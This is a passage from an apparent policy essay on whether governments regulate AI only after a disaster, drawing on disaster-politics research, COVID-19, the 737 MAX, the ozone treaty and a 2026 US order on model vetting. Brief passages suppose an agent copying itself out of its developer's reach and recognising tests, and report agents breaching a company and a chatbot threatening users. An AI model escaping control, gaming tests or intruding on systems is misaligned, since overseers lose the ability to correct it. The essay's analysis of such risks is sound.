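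Tan also assumes that a catastrophe harms both players equally, and he lists this as a limitation. The assumption is reasonable for human extinction but less so for a smaller disaster, which may do the most harm to the country that caused it. If the leader would lose 1,000 and the follower 500, following becomes better than leading by 30. Tan discusses a disaster that makes players raise their estimate of D, but a disaster could also lower p by making them think their own system is less likely to be safe. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the advantage of leading drops from 70 to 40, which is still enough to keep them racing.

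Tan later adds a regulator to the basic model that can fine whoever deploys an unsafe AGI, a penalty the follower doesn't share. In his equations, a penalty of twice D would align the leader's decision with the two players' joint interests. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much money in advance, but a smaller penalty can also work. In the example with D at 1,000, a penalty of 400 would make following slightly better than leading. An agreement to split the gains equally would also remove the reason to go first.

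Tan therefore allows that a warning shot can slow the race if it is severe enough to make players and regulators adopt such penalties or profit-sharing. This means Tan concedes a good deal to people who expect a disaster to produce regulation. The model gives less reason for hope about rival states than about rival companies. One government can penalise every company within its borders, but no authority can penalise both the United States and China, so they would have to agree on the penalty themselves.

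### COVID-19 and the missing treaty

COVID-19 drew a great deal of attention from Congress and the press. DeLeo and colleagues counted references to new infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the official record of debates in Congress, and in the *New York Times* from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They estimated that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases worldwide in a quarter was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and more than 300 per cent more newspaper stories. The usual reading of their statistical model would make both increases larger. They had only nine months of data on the pandemic.

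Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to Covid-19, including a relief programme of about $2 trillion, paid sick leave and loans to small businesses. All dealt with the emergency, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought that deeper reform would probably come once the crisis had passed. In December 2022, Congress adopted some preparedness measures, including a new White House office for pandemics, but they were modest next to the relief spending.

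International rules took longer. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared an emergency. The agreement gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, according to the text quoted in the Pan American Health Organization's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Governments also left the most contentious part, on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them, for a later annex. In July 2026 they again failed to agree on it. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have to hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving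 the resulting vaccines.

Countries can't sign and ratify the agreement until they have the annex, so the agreement doesn't yet bind anyone. The new target for the annex is the Assembly's meeting in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). This is little progress after one of the largest shocks in living memory, but governments did achieve something. Villarreal (2025), in *Expanding the Core Foundations of Global Health Law through a Pandemic Agreement*, calls the adoption of the main text a milestone but regrets missed opportunities. States also amended WHO's existing health regulations in 2024. The amendments have bound most states since September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

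### The second crash

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had caused an automatic control system to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond. Boeing began work on new software, and the aircraft kept flying. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the model could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its service life. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March, after most other countries.

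Investigators suspected the control system within days of the first crash, and the FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft at once, so slow attribution doesn't explain the delay. But people could still take the more comfortable view that better instructions for pilots and better maintenance at one airline would be enough while Boeing prepared its fix. That view became much harder to believe after satellite data showed that the second aircraft had followed a similar path. Congress tightened the rules for approving new aircraft in December 2020.

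Even if a single harm would change little, the two crashes suggest that there may be more than one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan (2017) indicating that policy windows usually open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. Experience in neighbouring places may count too. If this is right, even a harm that leads to no law can make the next one harder to explain away.

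Leicht is less hopeful about repetition. He suspects that a policymaker's views are easiest to shape the first time she asks her staff what they think about AI. If a deepfake scandal prompts that conversation, parties will take positions and pass laws with deepfakes in mind, and people will have already made up their minds when a harm with more bearing on advanced AI occurs. The public may also tire of repeated harms. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. With only six storms in each group, differences between the storms might account for some of the drop.

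The Boeing crashes were unusually easy to connect, because they involved the same model and the same control system less than five months apart. A chatbot that encourages a suicide, a trading program that causes a market crash and a dispatch agent that fails would look like three separate problems unless someone had persuaded the public that they were connected. Harms also take time to accumulate, and society has to be able to recover from the later ones. The second 737 crash was about as deadly as the first, but a second AI harm could involve a much more capable system and do far more damage.

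## The view that waiting for harm is too late and leaders can act sooner

If later AI harms could be much larger than early ones, a government that waits for a harm it can't ignore risks that harm being very large. People who hold the third view think this risk is both unwise and unnecessary, because leaders can be persuaded to act beforehand. These are separate claims, since leaders might still wait even if waiting is very dangerous.

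### The argument from irreversibility

The case against waiting has three premises.

1. Trial and error works only if people survive the first serious error and can correct what caused it.
2. Some failures of advanced AI might be impossible to survive or correct.
3. Nothing guarantees that a smaller failure will come first.

If all three are true, a government that waits for harm may get its first clear lesson after the point of no return. In the invented ambulance failure, the city can correct the error by switching the agent off and bringing back human dispatchers while an inquiry finds the fault. If an agent instead copied itself onto computers in many countries, out of its developer's reach, and kept pursuing a goal that nobody intended, an inquiry might explain how this happened, but nobody could switch the agent off.

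Hardly anyone disputes that people must survive their errors to learn from them, but this premise leaves out tests, where engineers can make errors without anyone getting hurt. For example, a developer can give an AI agent a chance to escape from an isolated network and see whether it tries. The result is reassuring only if the agent would behave the same way outside the test, which is hard to know if it can recognise when it is being tested.

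David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, doubts the premise that a failure might be unsurvivable, at least for the models of early 2026. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) quote him in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* as saying that people were treating the new models "like some existential threat". He didn't think they were one, as long as everyone used the same tools to improve their security. He was talking about models that find flaws in software, so his remark is weak evidence about more capable systems.

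The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that attaching a probability to that premise is meaningless, because no past data exist to check the estimate against. This is a serious difficulty, because the three premises alone don't settle how much a government should spend on prevention. That depends on how likely an uncorrectable failure is, how far early rules would reduce that likelihood, and what the rules would cost. Without the first figure, no one can use the argument to show that a particular rule is worth its cost. But a government that waits because the probability is unknown is in practice treating it as small.

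People who expect many small failures before a large one reject the last premise, or think it proves less than it seems to. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), took this position in a 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the argument. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from earlier failures. Small failures have happened since. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

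The premise is only that such failures are not guaranteed, so a few examples can't refute it, though they do make it more likely that people will get some warning. But the warning may not concern the right danger. Developers who see an agent break into a company to do well in a test may learn little about one that hides its aims for months. A good record can also mislead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell say that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before it broke apart in 1986.

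### How much proof to ask for first

Legislators usually debate this argument as a question of evidence. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence.

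Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with ordinary computers. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt any "highly committal" policy.

This caution is reasonable, because a rule against a danger that nobody has observed may be aimed at the wrong thing, and its burdens begin immediately. Early fears about AI have sometimes been exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

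Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence governments are waiting for may never appear, because the companies that hold much of it decide what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, because they depend on how millions of people use a system.

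Casper and colleagues propose to resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as banning an ingredient limits food makers. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, much as requiring nutrition labels does for food makers. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list fifteen goals, such as registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully met only one, by having a government institute for AI safety.

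Some proponents of acting sooner also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign of delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair reason to question the motives behind such calls, but by 1965 researchers had figures showing that cigarettes were killing large numbers of people, and nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes.

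The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors want strong evidence before highly committal policies, which are mostly the substantive rules that Casper and colleagues are also willing to postpone. Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, in September 2025, although no AI disaster had happened in the year since his veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

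However, process rules may not be enough for someone who accepts the argument from irreversibility. A government that has registered a dangerous model knows it exists but hasn't stopped anyone from running it. If the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, some limits would have to come before any harm shows they are needed. Casper and colleagues don't argue for such early limits. One compromise is to write the limits now and have them take effect only when tests find a specified capability.

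### Whether leaders would act to protect themselves

An online essay from August 2026 argues that leaders will accept limits on AI without a disaster once they understand that they are in danger themselves. Politicians could wait to act on oil spills and unsafe medicines because these mostly hurt other people, but a single AI failure could kill everyone, politicians included. According to the essay, leaders who realised this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone had set one off.

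The comparison is only partly encouraging. The American government took the idea of an atomic bomb seriously before one existed, but it responded by building one, largely because it feared Germany would do so first. In 1946, after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a way to abolish nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on inspections or who would disarm first. Leaders who fear for their own lives may still fear a rival more, as they do in Tan's model of the race to deploy AGI.

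A reader of the essay objected that people don't reason their way to beliefs like this. The reader argued that most beliefs are partly emotional and change when something visceral happens, seldom because of an abstract forecast. The reader also suggested that realistic scenarios, films or even a video game could have the same effect as a real event.

There is at least one precedent for a leader acting sooner. Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) recounts that Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether it could happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, which gave Reagan grounds to act. Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

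Plain warnings have some effect on the public too. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

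So concern can rise without a disaster, but the experiments measured only what people reported after reading headlines. They can't show whether the concern would last or whether a minister would respond to it. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has tried persuading legislators directly. More than a hundred MPs and members of the House of Lords have publicly backed its call for AI safety measures, but the government's AI bill has stalled.

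### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best historical case for this view. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Nobody had yet detected this damage, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 because of the prediction. Producers went on resisting wider controls.

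In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. The finding surprised specialists, and satellite images soon showed the public a hole larger than the United States. In September 1987 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened the limits, and the world has now phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

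The discovery of the ozone hole prompted action, as the deaths in 1937 had for American drug law. In both cases, much was already in place. The United Nations Environment Programme had been bringing governments together on the subject for years, the new convention gave them a place to negotiate, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes. Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty, although the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation. The delegates signed before scientists had settled what was causing the hole. Research flights over Antarctica that same season provided the strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible.

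This is good evidence that governments can act without identifiable victims or complete proof, but weaker evidence that they will act on a forecast alone, because the binding international limits came only after scientists had measured a large physical change. The nearest AI equivalent to that measurement would be a test showing that an existing system can do something dangerous. AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and its customers could switch to another chemical, whereas a company that sells frontier models has no substitute to offer.

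### Sputnik

A harmless event can also move leaders in the opposite direction. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, who ran the US Navy's research office, called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Most Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet advances, including a long-range missile test that August, but were not very worried. The satellite alarmed them because a country that could launch it might also be able to send a nuclear warhead to the United States.

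Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into science and language teaching. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Members of Congress had been trying to pass federal aid for education for years, so here too an event helped existing proposals.

Sputnik shows that leaders can respond quickly when nobody has been hurt. But they responded by speeding up their own space program, because a rival's achievement had alarmed them. Leaders could see a startling AI capability the same way, particularly if it appeared first in China.

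### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave access only to selected partners. The model had not caused a disaster, and President Trump had little sympathy for regulation. On his first day back in office, he had rescinded his predecessor's order asking developers to carry out safety evaluations.

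Officials reacted within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to Ramkumar and colleagues, who cite unnamed sources. By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the process to the FDA's approval of drugs.

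Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would become a licensing system. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

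Mythos Preview very probably prompted the order, although the order's text mentions neither the model nor Anthropic. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Bond and Shivaram, 2026) says that more powerful models, Mythos Preview in particular, had "spooked some federal officials" and led the White House to reverse course. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also traces the order to Mythos Preview. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) says only that plans for the order followed Anthropic's announcement. The timing and Bessent's public remarks about the model fit the claim that it prompted the order.

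Officials were also responding to the spread of this kind of capability and to pressure from the president's own side. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched the model's capabilities. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than sixty other figures allied with Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

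The order they produced, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was mild. It gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The leaked draft had allowed ninety days. The National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. CSIS concluded that concern about Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach, and noted that most major developers had already agreed to let another federal body test their models.

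The agencies met the 1 August deadline, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House wouldn't disclose what they had written. It still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A capability alone had brought the problem to the president and led to a signed order in about two months, which is faster than the response to most disasters, but the order put no legal duty on any developer.

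The administration did take a binding step soon afterwards. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the government believed it had learned of a way around a safeguard. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), critics said the Commerce Department's order amounted to licensing, which Trump had ruled out in an order he signed ten days earlier.

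Leaders can therefore impose a binding restriction very quickly, before a disaster. This one applied to a single company under export-control powers and set no general standard for other developers to follow. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise when an AI-based cyber threat arrived. They expected it to overreach and wanted Congress to write stable rules first.

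## What studies show about disasters, vivid stories and political response

Famous successes such as the nuclear conventions can't show how often a harm moves leaders to act. A few political scientists have therefore started from harms such as earthquakes, floods, oil spills and wars, including those that led to no political response. Psychologists have tested the related belief that one vivid victim moves people more than a large number does. None of these studies is about AI, and only some measure policy as well as attention.

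### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and reactors

In *After Disaster*, Birkland recorded each American disaster's size, such as deaths or the value of damaged property, and its scope, or how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the agenda grew around it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), an article drawn from the same research, reported that most of the events changed which issues dominated their field. The effect varied widely with the type of event and with who was already organised around the subject.

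The politics of earthquakes and hurricanes differ, even though both can destroy towns. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, points out that the public notices hurricanes more, while the remedies for earthquake damage are technical and tend to stay within small scientific communities.

The contrast between oil and nuclear power is sharper. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified to congressional committees more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. The nuclear industry was much more willing to testify after Three Mile Island. Birkland attributes this partly to the lack of visible damage, which let the industry claim a success, and partly to how polarised the debate over nuclear power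 already was.

Birkland doubts the common belief that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident ended reactor building in America. He cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power was dead for all practical purposes by 1974. Anyone who looked only at the years after 1979 would blame the accident for a decline that had already happened.

In his early work, Birkland measured how much people said after a disaster, but not what they said. He later called that work's account of learning, in which officials study the fault that an event exposes and correct it, "rather mechanistic". In September 2001, hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got past cockpit doors that did not lock. If learning worked that way, Congress would have concentrated on checkpoints and doors. It did address both, but the debate also covered bomb detectors,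 controls on airport employees and many other measures. Specialists had been discussing these since the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, and the attack gave them a chance to promote measures they already wanted.

He also cautions that scholars tend to study "domains prone to disaster", fields where such events are fairly common and someone is used to responding to them. His findings may therefore overstate the effect an event would have in a field without that history.

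### Events that leaders ignored

The European Council brings together the European Union's heads of state and government. It meets only a few times a year and has to cover everything from farm prices to wars, so a place on its agenda is hard to get. In *Upsetting the agenda*, Alexandrova (2015) measured how often disasters and violence outside the Union reached that agenda. She used three international databases to list 4,725 events between 1975 and 2012: disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, terrorist attacks with at least 100 dead or injured, and armed conflicts, counted once for each year they lasted. She then searched the official conclusions of every Council meeting for references to each event.

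The leaders mentioned 97 of the 4,725 events, about 2 per cent. These included 80 of the 1,110 attacks and conflicts but only 17 of the 3,615 disasters. With other factors held constant, the odds of a leader mentioning a disaster were roughly a tenth of those for a violent event. Leaders were also more likely to mention events closer to home, at least violent ones. Neighbouring countries had about 8 per cent of all the events but 44 per cent of those the leaders mentioned.

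The number of deaths had only a small effect. A thousand extra deaths raised a disaster's odds of a mention by less than 1 per cent, and a violent event's by about 4 per cent. Crises also competed for attention, so an event was less likely to be mentioned in a year with many others. The Haiti earthquake of January 2010 killed more than 200,000 people. The EU's foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting about it, but the heads of government devoted their next summit to Greece's debts and did not mention Haiti in their conclusions.

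The 2 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of the chance that an AI disaster would get leaders' attention. Alexandrova deliberately excluded events inside the Union, where leaders answer to the victims and their families at elections. She also counted only mentions in the published conclusions. A mention could be a sentence of condolence, and leaders may have discussed at length events that they left out. Her databases had no entries for oil spills or financial crises, which an AI failure might well resemble.

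She calls violent events "manmade" but groups industrial accidents such as Chernobyl, which came from the disaster database, with floods. If her pattern holds for AI, leaders abroad would be much more likely to take up an attack carried out with an AI system than an AI accident that killed the same number of people.

Alexandrova also cites van Assche (2012), who started with the large jumps in attention on the Belgian government's agenda and found that about 40 per cent were related to focusing events. The two results are compatible because events can cause many of the sudden changes in what leaders discuss even though very few events cause one.

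### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

A mention in a summit's conclusions shows only that leaders paid attention to an issue. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in policy. Between 2007 and 2015, governments reported their progress under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, scoring themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning, public education and emergency preparedness. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed between the first and second halves of the period. They compared this change with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards that struck the country from 2007 to 2011, and with the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected.

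The researchers compared each country's disasters with its own long-term average, because a flood that is routine in Bangladesh might be the worst in living memory elsewhere. They used records of 10,976 events since 1970.

Most countries reported improvement, but those that had suffered more than usual reported no more improvement than the rest. For every measure of severity, the correlation with improvement was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This hardly depended on a country's wealth or the type of hazard. Japan's losses were more than three times its average because the period included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident, but its score did not change. Chile's losses were more than five times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of the 85 countries.

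Officials rated their own work, which is a weakness, although they had no financial stake in the result. Some countries may also have started with ratings so high that they had little room to improve, but the researchers found that starting ratings made no real difference to the overall pattern.

Two other limits matter more here. Every country in the sample had at least one disaster in those years, so the study compares worse periods with milder ones and can't show what a government would have done without a disaster. Most of the events also weren't focusing events in the ordinary sense, since ten deaths or a hundred affected people were enough to enter the database. An important law that followed one extraordinary earthquake could be hidden in an average of 22 marks. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that a harm will eventually lead to a policy of prevention just because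 it is severe enough.

### Voters, relief and prevention

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses data on about 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to test whether voters reward disaster spending. The president's party did better in counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief in the preceding three years. Most of this relief was direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, made no detectable difference to the vote.

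Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $7.37 in damage within a single four-year election cycle. Including later savings raised the total to about $15, assuming that the works depreciate by 6 per cent a year and discounting future savings at 4 per cent a year. These figures are averages over projects the government chose to fund, presumably the more urgent ones, so the next dollar would probably save somewhat less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparation.

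The same study found that when damage in a county rose, relief spending there rose too, but spending on preparation did not respond significantly. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told the researchers that its growing emphasis on relief came partly from criticism that the government had failed to help victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) think that political scientists have blamed voters unfairly. In large national surveys, they found that most Americans wanted more spending on prevention and preferred it to relief. People kept this view when told it would mean higher taxes or less relief, and after hearing opposing arguments. They also said they would reward candidates who pursued prevention. Because survey answers don't commit people to anything, the researchers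 also checked real votes, and found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

Both papers could be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and voters can't reward a flood wall they have never heard of. Relief arrives while the disaster is still in the news. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators typically believe their constituents care more about relief than about preparedness.

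Personal experience of disasters doesn't seem to make people more willing to prepare for them, either. Bechtel and Mannino (2021) found that Americans in areas with many wildfires or hurricanes were no more willing to pay for preparation than people in safer places. This weakens the case that a visceral event would persuade the public of the need to prevent the next one.

After the hypothetical ambulance failure, a head of government who follows these incentives will compensate the forty families and pay for extra dispatchers. She could do both within weeks, and everyone would see it. A law on testing AI agents would at best prevent future failures, and few voters would thank her for that.

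### One victim or many

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for one sick child's operation but barely react to a tax decision that will let hospitals decline and cause a few extra deaths. People give more help to a particular person they can picture than to victims they know only as a number, which researchers now call the identifiable victim effect. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, distinguish it from the victim number effect, in which willingness to donate often falls as the number of victims rises.

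In the best-known experiment, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire and then gave them a chance to donate some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave only $1.43. In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that one sick child, identified by name and picture, raised more money than a group of eight.

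Later studies have found a much weaker effect, or none. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. Identification therefore explained a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in willingness to help (the square of the correlation). The effect was larger in narrower conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single child living in poverty. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment online with about a thousand people and found no effect.

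*The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) is more relevant to politics than most of this research because it covers support for policies as well as donations and volunteering. An appeal about one victim was no more effective than an appeal about many at increasing any of the three. The researchers acknowledge that their appeals may have differed from earlier ones in some way that mattered, and that people who think less analytically may respond more to a single victim.

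*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) may explain why people still believe that vivid stories prompt action. In several of its experiments, a child's picture and description made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. In one, participants read either a plain description of a hospital's work or a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer. The letter had the stronger emotional effect but apparently made people less willing to donate. A campaigner who saw only the emotional response would naturally conclude that the letter would increase donations.

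All of these experiments measured what people did or intended to do within minutes of reading a page or two. In politics, a story can run for months and reach ministers through angry constituents, so the experiments don't rule out that stories have influence there. But they remove the main experimental reason for thinking that one identifiable victim of an AI system would move people much more than a good set of figures.

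### Stories told to officials

Legislators may not respond as donors do, and researchers have run very few experiments on people who make policy. In 2011 Ross Brownson and colleagues published one with about 290 legislators, legislative staff and executive officials in six American states. Each received one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, which centred on either a woman's story or data and gave either statewide or more local figures. Readers found all the versions clear and credible, but staff tended to expect to use a brief more if it centred on a story, and legislators if it centred on data.

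Liana Winett and colleagues (2021) tested messages about child care policy on state legislators and found that adding a narrative, a technique advocates commonly recommend, could reduce the legislators' support. Perhaps politicians discount sad stories because they hear so many from lobbyists, or perhaps a story about one family leads them to argue about that family's choices.

Two experiments on American state officials provide little evidence, and both relied on what participants said they would do. Neither could reproduce the situation that matters most to a minister, in which millions of voters have heard the same story.

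### The Post Office and the television drama

That situation arose in Britain in January 2024. From 1999 the Post Office had installed Horizon, accounting software from the technology company Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Errors in the software made it look as if money was missing. The sub-postmasters, self-employed people who ran the branches, had to make up the difference, many from their savings. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself, and some went to prison.

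The facts came out slowly but publicly. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009, and the BBC broadcast an investigation in 2015. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a public inquiry was soon questioning witnesses on camera. But by the end of 2023 the courts had overturned fewer than a hundred convictions, because each person had to appeal separately.

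ITV broadcast the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on the first four evenings of 2024. On 10 January, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the government would legislate to clear people wrongly convicted in the Post Office scandal. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May and quashed hundreds of convictions at once, which Parliament had not done before. Lawyers worried about politicians overruling the courts. The Act came less than five months after the drama, but more than twenty years after the first wrongful prosecutions.

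The drama revealed very little that a reader of the judgments didn't know. Two of its main characters, Alan Bates and Jo Hamilton, had already been named as victims in the *Computer Weekly* article in 2009, fifteen years earlier. This suggests that identifiable victims alone weren't enough to make Parliament act.

The drama's main contribution was to give millions of people the whole story in the same week. The harm had fallen on one branch at a time over many years, which is nearly the opposite of a focusing event, and each victim had been told that nobody else was having trouble. After the drama, ministers could assume that their constituents had seen it and knew that ministers had no excuse for not having heard. More than a million people signed a petition for Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, to lose an honour the government had given her, and she said she would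 return it.

It also made a technical fault easy to grasp. In one scene, Hamilton follows the helpline's instructions and watches the shortfall on her screen double. Viewers can see what is wrong without understanding accounting software or reading the High Court's judgment on the system, which ran to hundreds of pages.

Other conditions were unusually favourable to a quick response. In December 2023 the independent board that advised ministers on compensation had already recommended overturning all the convictions. A bill to allow more time for compensation payments was already before Parliament. A general election was due within a year, no party defended the convictions, and the government owned the Post Office. The drama probably overcame ministers' hesitation about overruling the courts, but one case can't show how much it sped up the response. Few of the many television dramas about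 injustice are followed by an Act of Parliament.

The Act also provided relief by clearing people whom the courts had already harmed. It did not change the rule that English courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. That presumption had made it very hard for sub-postmasters to challenge Horizon's figures. The government did not ask for views on changing it until January 2025, a year after the broadcast.

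### Predicting the response to one event

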